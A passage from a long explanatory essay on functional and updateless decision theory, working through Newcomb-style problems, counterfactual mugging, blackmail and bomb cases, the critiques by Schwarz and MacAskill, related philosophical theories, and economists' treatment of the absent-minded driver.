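Fiona can predict her own choice, so she is already almost certain that the million is there. She still leaves the extra $1,000, because to consider taking it she has to imagine F returning something else, and in that hypothetical the predictor would have foreseen it and left the box empty. She doesn't believe that anything travels back in time, but when she imagines her choice changing, she imagines an accurate forecast of it changing too.

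### Paying after the coin has landed

UDT has stranger consequences when the agent already knows how things turned out, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where the agent does not know what is in the box. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money. The agent will never meet Omega again.

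Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the coin lands tails, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit, so an agent that narrows its beliefs to the tails case refuses, whether it follows CDT or EDT. A UDT agent compares the policies using its original probabilities and pays. An agent using the FDT formula also pays, because that formula does not narrow the agent's beliefs either.

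CDT and EDT agents would both agree to pay if asked early enough, but they change their minds at different moments. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a copy. According to LessWrong, a CDT agent will commit to paying before the scan, when its commitment can still affect the copy. After the scan it will refuse, even if it has not yet seen the coin. An EDT agent that treats the copy's choice as good evidence about its own will agree until it learns that the coin came up tails. TDT did not clearly cover the case. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says TDT's answer seems "undefined", and in his 2009 sketch Yudkowsky allowed that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of its open problems.

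Commenters on Nesov's post asked why Omega should be more likely than a being that does the opposite and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused. If the agent might meet either of them, paying is the better policy only when the chance of meeting the second is below about 33 per cent. Whether an agent following UDT should pay a stranger who tells this story therefore depends on which situations it thought likely to begin with. Critics can fairly ask why the agent should still use those old probabilities when it now knows better.

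### A hitchhiker, a smoker and two blackmailers

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which acting on an earlier plan looks more sensible. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, a person is dying in the desert. A driver will take them to the city if they agree to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. The person considers dying as bad as losing $1,000,000.

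Once in the city, Carl refuses to pay because he sees nothing to gain by it. Eve refuses too, since she already knows that she is safe and learning that she had paid would only be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there. Fiona pays. If the driver misjudges 1 per cent of people of either kind, the average loss is $10,990 for a person who will pay and $990,000 for one who will not.

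Many people who would pay the driver would still take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Here the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent, on seeing it, to leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as the hitchhiker's, because in both the agent gives up a sure $1,000 after the large prize is safe. They suspect that people judge the two differently because a hitchhiker who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved their life. That explanation may be right, but it supports their view only if the moral element is a distraction. Someone could equally conclude that the hitchhiker ought to pay for moral reasons, even though keeping the money is in their self-interest.

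The smoking lesion is the standard case against EDT. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people like smoking and gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer, which 1 per cent of other people also get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Eve refrains, because learning that she smoked would suggest that she had the lesion. Carl and Fiona smoke, because their choice cannot affect whether they have it.

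Nozick had challenged one-boxers to say what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like this. Yudkowsky answered with a version about chewing gum and a gene. A causal decision theorist who could make a binding resolution in advance would resolve to take one box, because that would cause the predictor to fill it. The same person would have no reason to resolve to avoid gum, because the gene's presence, unlike the predictor's action, doesn't depend on how the person decides.

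Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it. They argue that the agent has to be unsure of her own desires, and that if everyone in her population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation between smoking and cancer. Ellery Eells had similarly defended EDT by arguing that an agent with enough self-knowledge usually learns nothing more from her own act.

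Soares and Fallenstein described a case that this defence does not cover. An investor thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the investor perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends the investor a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. The message explains this rule.

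An EDT agent that receives the message pays, while CDT and FDT agents refuse. Given the message, paying implies that there is no scandal, so the EDT agent expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An investor who would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one who would refuse, because the payer receives the message in the 99.6 per cent of cases without a scandal.

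In a second blackmail case, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing both parties $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that the victim will pay. Once the program is running, Eve and Carl both pay, so blackmailing them is profitable. Fiona would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly leaves her alone. If the predictions are imperfect, her choice depends on the error rate. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets 0.09 per cent of people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded, and she still refuses. At 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she would pay.

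| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | two boxes | one box |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Smoking lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| Message about the scandal | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Threat to publish a secret | pay | pay | refuse |

### The case that FDT agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the average amount each kind of agent ends up with. EDT does badly in some of these problems and CDT in others, but Fiona does at least as well as both in every one. They add that EDT and CDT agents would, if they could, commit themselves in advance to doing what she does in the transparent-box problem. Fiona needs no commitment and has no reason to avoid information, whereas an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, because if she didn't see the million she would take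 one box and probably be rich.

A CDT agent can't fully fix its flaws by rewriting itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, in which each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends rewriting the program to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. Afterwards it recommends no change, because the two programs no longer affect each other. Which decision theory CDT recommends therefore depends on when the program chooses, even though its goals stay the same. Anyone who obtained the original source code before the rewriting could exploit this.

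Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT can fail when no predictor is rewarding anyone. In one story, Death has perfectly predicted whether Carl, who follows CDT, will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for him there. Somebody offers to sell Carl a truly random coin for $1. Even Death cannot predict how it will land, so letting it choose the city would give Carl a 50 per cent chance of survival. Carl knows that he will die without it. But when he weighs his options, he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he calculates that he already has at least an even chance and declines the coin.

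Two-boxers usually reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. One can invent a predictor that does, such as one that rewards people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent decides. They call a problem "fair" if its outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and report that they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

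This claim is weaker than it sounds, because they have no exact definition of fairness. In a difficult case they give themselves, somebody keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, although the punishment depends only on acts. They think the problem is unfair to her, but could not give a general rule for turning it into an equally unfair problem for Carl. Without such a rule, the record consists of a handful of problems, several of which MIRI's own researchers designed. Causal decision theorists also dispute the measure of success, since by their own measure Fiona always leaves $1,000 behind.

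### Imagining an output that the function cannot have

FDT also depends on a kind of reasoning that nobody has yet made precise. Suppose an agent is a deterministic program, F. Its code and input logically determine its output, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. If F returns "one box" on a given input, it is logically impossible for F to return "two boxes" on that input. To find out that one box is better, however, the agent has to evaluate a counterpossible, namely what would happen if F returned "two boxes".

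Carl avoids this form of the problem because he imagines only his body acting differently, not the function giving a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is no more realistic. In a deterministic world his body could not have acted differently either, and with a perfect predictor he ends up imagining that the predictor made a mistake. But Carl's hypothetical contains no logical contradiction, and Pearl supplied an exact method for calculating with it.

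Conditional probability and ordinary deduction don't work for Fiona here, just as they didn't work for the agent choosing between the five- and ten-dollar bills. She needs a way to say that if F had returned "two boxes", the prediction would have been different but arithmetic and the weather would have been the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares found that the agent cannot avoid the difficulty by asking what would happen if it used a different function. The predictor has studied the function that the agent actually uses. If the agent imagines only swapping in another one, the prediction stays the same, and the agent reasons like Carl again. For the prediction to change too, the agent has to imagine that the predictor foresaw its actual function behaving as the other one does, which is the original counterpossible.

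In their worked examples, Yudkowsky and Soares fill the gap with a diagram. They draw an arrow from F to the prediction in Newcomb's problem but none between F and the lesion, and the formula then gives the answers they want. They say they do not know how an agent could discover such arrows for itself, or whether diagrams of Pearl's kind can represent them at all, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Soares and Fallenstein had written two years earlier that no fully satisfactory account existed, and Dai had left the same step to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

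Yudkowsky and Soares consider the obstacle technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The comparison is imperfect, because the mathematician does not know which of the two is impossible, while Fiona is almost certain which output her function will return and must still reason sensibly about the other.

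## How did academic philosophers judge functional decision theory?

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper on functional decision theory (FDT) to a philosophy journal, which rejected it. One of the referees, Wolfgang Schwarz, works on decision theory and admired much of Yudkowsky's other writing. He published an edited version of his report on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), partly to explain why the theory had found so little support among academic philosophers.

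### The referee's report

Schwarz still found serious problems in the paper after one round of revisions, but advised the editors to let Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit after major changes. The editors rejected it. Schwarz thought this understandable, since highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 per cent of submissions.

Schwarz held that a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper met only the first standard. He did not count his disagreement against it, writing, "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers."

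Schwarz strongly disagreed with FDT. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin someone unless they pay $1, and the victim will never face such a situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer predicts well enough, on the grounds that such a blackmailer seldom targets people who would refuse. Schwarz could not see how that matters once the blackmailer has arrived. But he admitted that this was not much of an objection, because neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

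A defender of FDT commented on the post in 2022 that Schwarz had the theory wrong, because an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz replied that some blackmailers would be reliable enough for the agent to refuse even $1. Both are right, because FDT's advice depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly targets people who would refuse. With $1,000,000 at stake, the agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer makes that mistake less than one time in a million.

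Schwarz also thinks that agents can be made to resist blackmail by changing their preferences instead of their decision theory. A proud person who would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit will refuse under CDT. Someone who cares as much about their twin's prison sentence as their own has a good causal reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The same defender replied that this abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy. That is a fair point about the dilemmas, which stipulate what the agent wants, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's claim that a CDT agent with decent preferences would do well in a world like ours, where agents almost never face a predictor like Newcomb's.

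### What the paper had not shown

Schwarz complained that the paper confused what would happen if an agent performed an act with what would happen if FDT recommended it. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the large one is empty. In ordinary English, an agent that took only the large box would get nothing, but Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes seemed to say that it would get a million. At other times they asked what would be in the box if FDT recommended taking only that one. If they meant the question about the act, FDT is a version of CDT with an odd view of conditionals, because Gibbard, Harper and Joyce also evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. But the blackmail case shows that Yudkowsky and Soares could not have meant that question. Refusing scores well there because the blackmailer probably stays away, in which case the agent never gets to refuse. Schwarz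 advised them to drop the claims about acts and state the theory only in terms of what FDT outputs.

The agent must still suppose something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares had found it reassuring that mathematicians reason easily about what would follow if a conjecture were false. Schwarz thought the comparison with mathematicians exposed a problem. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and keeps deducing until a contradiction appears. If FDT agents reason this way, they can deduce anything from the supposition that FDT recommends two boxes, including that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

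An agent could try to avoid this by not following the deductions through, but then its probabilities become incoherent. It presumably has to stay certain of elementary arithmetic while it imagines the different output, or it could not calculate anything. Yet such facts entail that the function does not return this output. The agent is therefore certain of some premises but rejects a conclusion they entail, which ordinary probability theory forbids.

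Schwarz thought this also undermined the paper's use of Joyce's representation theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares said they could adapt to FDT. The theorem assumes that when an agent supposes an act, its probabilities remain coherent and give that act probability 1. FDT seems to violate both assumptions. On the supposition that its procedure outputs "refuse", the agent will probably not meet the blackmailer and so will not refuse anyone. Schwarz objected because Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed a representation theorem that he doubted they could have, not because he required a new theory to come with one.

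He asked why they needed an impossible supposition at all. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible even if false. He guessed they had a reason for not doing this, but they did not give it in the paper.

Schwarz's complaint about "outperforms" concerned the central argument for FDT, that it does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem. The outcome of a fair problem must depend only on the agent's behaviour, and Schwarz asked what kind of dependence this meant. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. Causal decision theorists will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading of "fair" on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thought that reading was tailored to FDT.

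Schwarz later made the same point with a new case in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022). A demon predicts what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem and fills the opaque box only for two-boxers. Everyone then takes both boxes, so would-be two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and would-be one-boxers leave with $1,000. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition this problem is unfair, since the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to think it less fair than Newcomb's. A commenter replied that people constantly reward others for being trustworthy, while demons like this one are rare. That is a better answer than the definition, but it makes the case for FDT depend on which problems agents face.

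The remaining complaints were about scholarship. The paper did not mention Justin Fisher, whose "disposition-based decision theory" closely resembles FDT, or Gauthier, even though Soares and Fallenstein of MIRI had credited him in 2015. Schwarz also found the criticisms of CDT and EDT largely "unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". For example, the paper said that EDT requires an agent to perform any act it is already certain to perform, because the value of every alternative is undefined. Schwarz replied that many people deny the value is undefined, and that even if it were, he knew of no reason to rank a number above an undefined value.

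### MacAskill's bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill posted a second academic assessment, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), on LessWrong. Carl Shulman had suggested it as a quick way to understand why academic decision theorists dismissed a theory that many people on the forum took seriously. MacAskill said he was not much of a decision theorist and that the note was sloppier than a paper would be. The comments on the post are probably the most detailed exchange between the two sides.

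His best-known case has two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted the agent would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

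CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, the box with the bomb, for the same reason that it pays in counterfactual mugging. As a policy, taking Right always costs $100, while taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake. Left is therefore the better policy unless the agent considers dying this way worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

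MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent certain of the state of the world and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle. He considers FDT's recommendation in Bomb far less plausible than the worst advice CDT or EDT gives.

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied that the case describes a one-in-a-trillion-trillion accident and leaves out all the times the policy saves $100. He compared the objection to a gambler calling a bet at excellent odds irrational after losing it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it, whereas the gambler has nothing left to decide.

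Other defenders attacked Guaranteed Payoffs. Parfit's hitchhiker violates it by paying the driver once safely in town. A MIRI employee who had edited a different paper on FDT described a bet on a fair coin. The agent wins $2 or loses $1, but a predictor pays out only if it foresees that the agent would pay after losing. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing and so never collects, while someone who would pay makes 50 cents a toss on average. These cases show that following the principle can leave an agent worse off. MacAskill could accept this, as two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer.

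Some defenders suggested that the person who sees the bomb might be the predictor's simulation, in which case choosing Left would stop the predictor from placing a real bomb. Another commenter pointed out that this helps only if the agent cares about its copies. A selfish agent would take Right, reasoning that Left is harmless if it is a simulation and fatal if it is real. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thought this limitation mattered if UDT was meant to advise people, but not if it was meant for designing AI systems.

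### Predictors, nationalities and calculators

MacAskill also argued that FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. The problem arises even if the predictor does only slightly better than chance, and she can do that without running the agent's algorithm. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, she can ask where the agent comes from. FDT agents seem bound to treat such a link as a mere correlation, like the one in the smoking lesion problem, and take both boxes.

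Several defenders agreed and saw nothing wrong with it, since an English person who takes one box does not become Scottish. Demski, who was more sympathetic to MacAskill, suggested that the habit and the agent's reasoning might share a source. If a tenth of Scots two-box because of the same fairy tale, a Scot who imagines deciding differently may have to imagine that tenth deciding differently too. MacAskill answered the defenders that most people who favour one box do not first ask how the predictor works. He also wrote that FDT was less a theory than "a promissory note" without an account of which predictions depend on the agent's output.

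He then imagined a physical process that inclines people towards taking one box and also causes that box to be full. FDT recommends taking both boxes. But if a second agent inspects the process, predicts the choice and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends taking one. If this second agent is gradually made simpler, the recommendation has to change at some point. Defenders replied that tiny changes often reverse the best choice, as when the price of one hotel rises slightly above that of another. In the hotel case, however, the two options are almost equally good when the best choice changes, so it matters little which one is chosen. The reply works for FDT only if a prediction can depend on the chooser's output by degrees, or if the chooser can be unsure whether it does.

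MacAskill's deepest objection was that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He described an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. The two machines compute different functions if the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same function in different notation if its meaning is reversed abroad. Physics does not settle which description is right. Whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm would then depend on how someone interprets the predictor's computer.

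One commenter answered that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each output of one corresponds to exactly one output of the other, and that this is all FDT needs. But with enough freedom in choosing what corresponds to what, many other processes might also match the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagined that part of the American economy happened to match it, so that an agent supposing a different output would also have to suppose a different economy. Demski agreed that a good account of such correspondence must rule this out and that nobody had one. He added that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on which computations a brain performs needs such an account too.

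Like Schwarz, MacAskill found the claim that FDT "gets the most utility" unclear. He distinguished a standard of success from a method for achieving it. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but beginners play better if they follow rules such as not bringing the queen out early. If FDT is a method, it doesn't compete with CDT, which is a standard for judging acts. Which method works best also depends on the world. If people who followed FDT were burned at the stake, no parent should want their daughter to follow it. MacAskill preferred to apply CDT separately to each thing being judged, such as an act or a person's character. One can then say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

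Demski conceded that the paper "dropped the ball" on this point. He said FDT was an umbrella term, partly vague by design, whereas UDT has an exact standard, which is expected utility calculated with the agent's original probabilities. MacAskill objected that this standard would make an agent choose an avocado sandwich because it used to expect to prefer avocado, even after finding out that it prefers hummus. Demski gave a good answer, which was that the policy "take whichever I turn out to like" beats "always take avocado" even by the original probabilities, so the agent takes the hummus. He also argued that CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for future problems would often choose FDT, while an FDT agent would choose FDT. Judging acts and agents separately, as MacAskill does, accurately describes this mismatch between the theory an agent follows and the one it would choose,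 but does not explain why a theory of rational choice should have such a mismatch.

### The paper that a leading journal accepted

MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted another paper about FDT, and noted that a vote had once ranked the journal second in the field for quality. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend FDT as a solution to the counterexamples facing both CDT and EDT. These include a new one in which CDT rules out the best act because another act causes a better result whatever the state of the world.

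Ben Levinstein was an academic decision theorist at the University of Illinois. The published paper lists him first, but Soares was listed first on the earlier version, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017), which they presented at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle. They had more than two years to revise the paper between the workshop and its acceptance.

They also toned down the framing. The 2017 abstract said that CDT and EDT "both face fatal counterexamples", and MIRI announced the paper by saying that FDT gained more utility than all earlier theories in every case it considered. The published abstract drops the word "fatal". This small change removes the sort of claim that Schwarz had objected to, since few defenders of either theory think that any counterexample has refuted it. The title also places the paper in an existing discussion of Death in Damascus.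 Gibbard and Harper introduced that case to the literature, and Arif Ahmed added a coin that even Death cannot predict.

### Similar theories inside philosophy

Philosophers had been publishing theories of this general kind for more than thirty years. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) reviews several. In 1986 David Gauthier proposed that if following a plan maximises expected utility at one time, the agent should carry it out when the time comes to act. He did not say when to evaluate the plan, and in Newcomb's problem the recommendation depends on whether that is before or after the prediction. He later adopted a weaker view, on which an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never made the plan.

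In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990), the relevant time is when the agent actually made a resolution. An agent who hears about the predictor in advance resolves to take one box and later does so. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns of the prediction only when the boxes are on the table, and so has made no resolution and takes both.

In Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010), an agent follows the strategy it would have bound itself to before it had any evidence, whether or not it actually made such a resolution. This is the strategy s with the highest sum of ic(w : s) × u(w) over all possible worlds w, where ic is the agent's initial probability and u is its utility. The colon stands for a link between strategy and world that can be read either causally or evidentially. Wei Dai had posted an almost identical sum on LessWrong in 2009.

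Greene argues that one has to read the link causally, or the agent will give up smoking in the smoking lesion case. But the causal reading creates a new difficulty. Suppose the predictor acts at noon on 1 July 2017. Binding oneself to one box gains $1,000,000 if it is still morning and loses $1,000 if it is afternoon. One-boxing is better only if the initial probability of being before noon is above roughly 0.001, and it is hard to say what probability someone with no evidence should assign to that. Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem, because it does not rely on causes or times, and writes that its motivations "seem to align perfectly" with Meacham's.

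Greene also offers a justification for the whole family. He compares decision theorists with researchers testing a drug, and argues that the two camps disagree about what to test. Two-boxing wins if they test acts, holding fixed everything an act does not cause. But if they test decision theories, a theory that recommends one box does better because the predictor responds to the agent's theory. Greene adds a condition much like Yudkowsky and Soares's fairness condition: rewards must not depend on which theory the agent uses. A demon that kills followers of CDT is no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu treatment would not show that the treatment fails. Greene suspects, however, that no theory would do best in every problem that meets his conditions.

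Wolfgang Spohn reached one-boxing within CDT in a 2012 paper. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, explains that Spohn treats the agent's decision situation as a common cause of the act and the prediction. Barnett's work is an Oxford philosophy thesis supervised by Hilary Greaves, and its acknowledgements thank Demski and other participants in a 2017 summer programme that MIRI helped to run. The thesis defends a theory in which the agent imagines being a different kind of agent and follows only the causal consequences. Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares had not done something similar. The theory recommends one-boxing and smoking without impossible suppositions, but it gives up the purely logical links between separate copies of a program that had led MIRI to its own theory.

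### Content or presentation?

Schwarz thought the editors rejected the paper mainly because it was not as clear and accurate as it could have been, and not because its authors were outsiders. He believed it could have been published after a few more rounds of revision. The success of *Cheating Death in Damascus* supports him, because that paper centres on the same theory, relies on the same kind of counterfactual, and shares an author with the rejected paper. The work of Meacham, Spohn and Greene also shows that philosophers could publish in this area without accepting CDT or EDT as they stood.

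The distinction is not entirely clear, because some of Schwarz's complaints about the argument were also complaints about content. Every recommendation of FDT depends on a supposition that Yudkowsky and Soares had no account of, and better writing would not have fixed that. Still, referees can accept a paper that openly leaves a large problem unsolved. They are less likely to accept one that also claims a theorem it may not have proved and overlooks the work most closely related to it. The evidence is limited to two papers and a few referees, and journals reject almost all submissions, so luck may have played a part.

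The gap in the content better explains why philosophers who read about FDT were not persuaded. In his 2022 reply to the defender who had accused him of "major mistakes", Schwarz said that the "hubris" with which people usually defended FDT had also hurt it. He added that academic philosophers value discussions in which each side engages with the other's arguments.

### How many experts accept it?

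Philosophers have continued to discuss FDT in their journals. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) use it to sharpen David Lewis's complaint that EDT recommends acting to avoid bad news instead of bad events. They argue that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem cannot prove the complaint, because FDT also recommends one-boxing, but not for the sake of good news. They write FDT's formula exactly like CDT's, with a broader idea of what the agent can influence.

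Isaacs and Levinstein therefore offer a new case. Kidnappers toss a coin and will free their prisoner if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light shows green for heads or red for tails and is right 90 per cent of the time. A prisoner who sees red may pay $1 to make the light show red in any later round, and then forgets the choice. If he is not the sort of person who pays, a red light means a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he is, he may be in the second round after a green light in the first, which would make the chance 50 per cent, so his estimate falls between 50 and 90 per cent. Under EDT, he should pay, even though paying does not affect the coin, while under both CDT and FDT he should not. The calculation assumes that seeing red now is ordinary evidence about the coin, which some philosophers deny in cases of memory loss. Isaacs and Levinstein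 take no position on whether FDT is correct.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum went much further in June 2026. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* claims that the number of academic decision theorists who hold FDT is "literally zero". The post originally made an exception for Levinstein, until its author learned that he does not hold the theory. It also offers a new argument involving two predictors. One checks for a gene that goes with two-boxing in 99.9 per cent of people, and the other simulates the agent and makes exactly the same forecasts, errors included. FDT seems to recommend taking two boxes against the first predictor and one against the second, although the box would always have the same contents whichever predictor filled it. A defender can answer that the forecasts would differ if the agent's procedure had a different output, but that answer again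 relies on reasoning that nobody has explained.

Some readers rejected the headcount because, they said, it covers only philosophers who work at universities and publish in academic journals. They said some of the most influential philosophers now work at AI companies and independent research organisations, where a significant number accept some version of FDT, but they gave no figures. Including these philosophers seems reasonable, since working outside a university does not make them less expert, but organisations with roots in the same community as FDT may also be more likely to hire people who find it attractive.

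The PhilPapers Survey did not ask the minority of decision theorists who favoured one box which theory they relied on, so it cannot settle the matter. They may not all follow EDT. Schwarz noticed that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class did. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, which FDT recommends and EDT does not.

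## Why did economists take little notice of this work?

The evidence about economists is indirect. Schwarz and MacAskill published their objections to FDT, but there is no known referee report or commissioned review in which an economist does the same for any part of agent foundations. One can still compare what the field offered with what economists already had, which included a puzzle to which most of them gave the same answer as UDT, and programs that cooperate after reading each other's code.

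### The absent-minded driver

In 1997 the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published a puzzle and several replies to it. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar planning the trip home by highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, the second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and at each one the driver will not remember whether there was another before it.

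A driver who can't randomise should plan never to exit, which gives a payoff of 1. If the driver can instead randomise, continuing with probability q at each intersection, the chance of getting home is q(1 − q) and the chance of reaching the motel is q². The expected payoff is then 4q(1 − q) + q², or 4q − 3q². It is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Under this plan the driver meets the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so it seems right for a driver at an intersection to assign a 60 per cent chance to its being the first. If the driver now reconsiders the probability q of continuing, to be used from here on, the expected payoff is 0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q), which is highest at q = 1/3. By this calculation the old plan is worth 1.6 and the new one 1.8. The driver seems to have a reason to change the plan, even though the driver's preferences are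 the same and the driver always knew that an intersection would come. Yet a driver who always continued with probability 1/3 would average only 1. The only probability the driver would have no reason to change when reconsidering in this way is 4/9, which averages about 1.19, still less than the original plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no paradox. In their view, a driver at one intersection controls only what happens there, and must take the behaviour at the other as given. If the driver would continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing now is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The values are equal, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

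This works less well for a driver who can't randomise. If such a driver expects to continue at the other intersection, exiting now is worth 2 and continuing only 1. If the driver expects to exit there, this must be the first intersection, and continuing is better, so neither choice is stable. In their response to the symposium, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) also asked why anyone should treat a change of mind as a single event when the same circumstances will recur at the next intersection. They noted that most of the replies nevertheless arrived at q = 2/3, though in different ways.

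UDT also reaches this answer, and more simply. The same program receives the same input at both intersections, so it looks for the output that gives the best result over the whole trip. Wei Dai made this point in a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009). Dai wondered why Aumann and his co-authors had not just told the driver to remember the plan or work it out again. Dai suggested that perhaps this solution was too obvious to publish, or that they were thinking of people and not of an AI that could rewrite itself. Dai also saw it as a drawback that UDT never uses the probability of being at the first intersection, which seems as if it should matter.

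Economists had already recommended keeping to the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein called it "obviously the normative rule of behavior" twelve years before Dai's post. They were more interested in why the usual model of decisions allowed a conflict. One reason they considered is that Savage's states of the world must not depend on what the agent does, whereas being at the second intersection depends on what the driver did at the first. Treating "the predictor is right" as a state in Newcomb's problem raises the same worry.

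Their response also contains an example that could have come from MIRI. At each intersection, the driver runs a program to compute the rational strategy, then either accepts its output or replaces the program with one that always continues with some fixed probability. If the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3, then by the sums above it is better to switch to certain replacements, such as one that continues with probability 1/3, even though one would expect a rational driver to accept the recommendation. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed with the economist Ken Binmore that such problems would remain mysterious without "satisfactory algorithmic models of the players we study". EconPapers, an index of economics research, counts 158 citations of Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper, so economists hardly ignored the question.

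### Missing contracts

The driver faces this problem only because he forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein cite a well-known theorem that the best plan at the start remains the best plan later for someone who remembers everything they have seen and done. When a person with a good memory abandons a plan, economists look for the cause in the person's preferences or in the rules of the game.

Robert Strotz supplied the standard treatment of changing preferences in 1956. Someone might resolve in January to save money from March onwards, but prefer to spend it when March comes. Strotz's approach treats the January self and the March self as separate players, neither of whom can command the other, and looks for an equilibrium between them. The January self may find it worthwhile to lock the money away.

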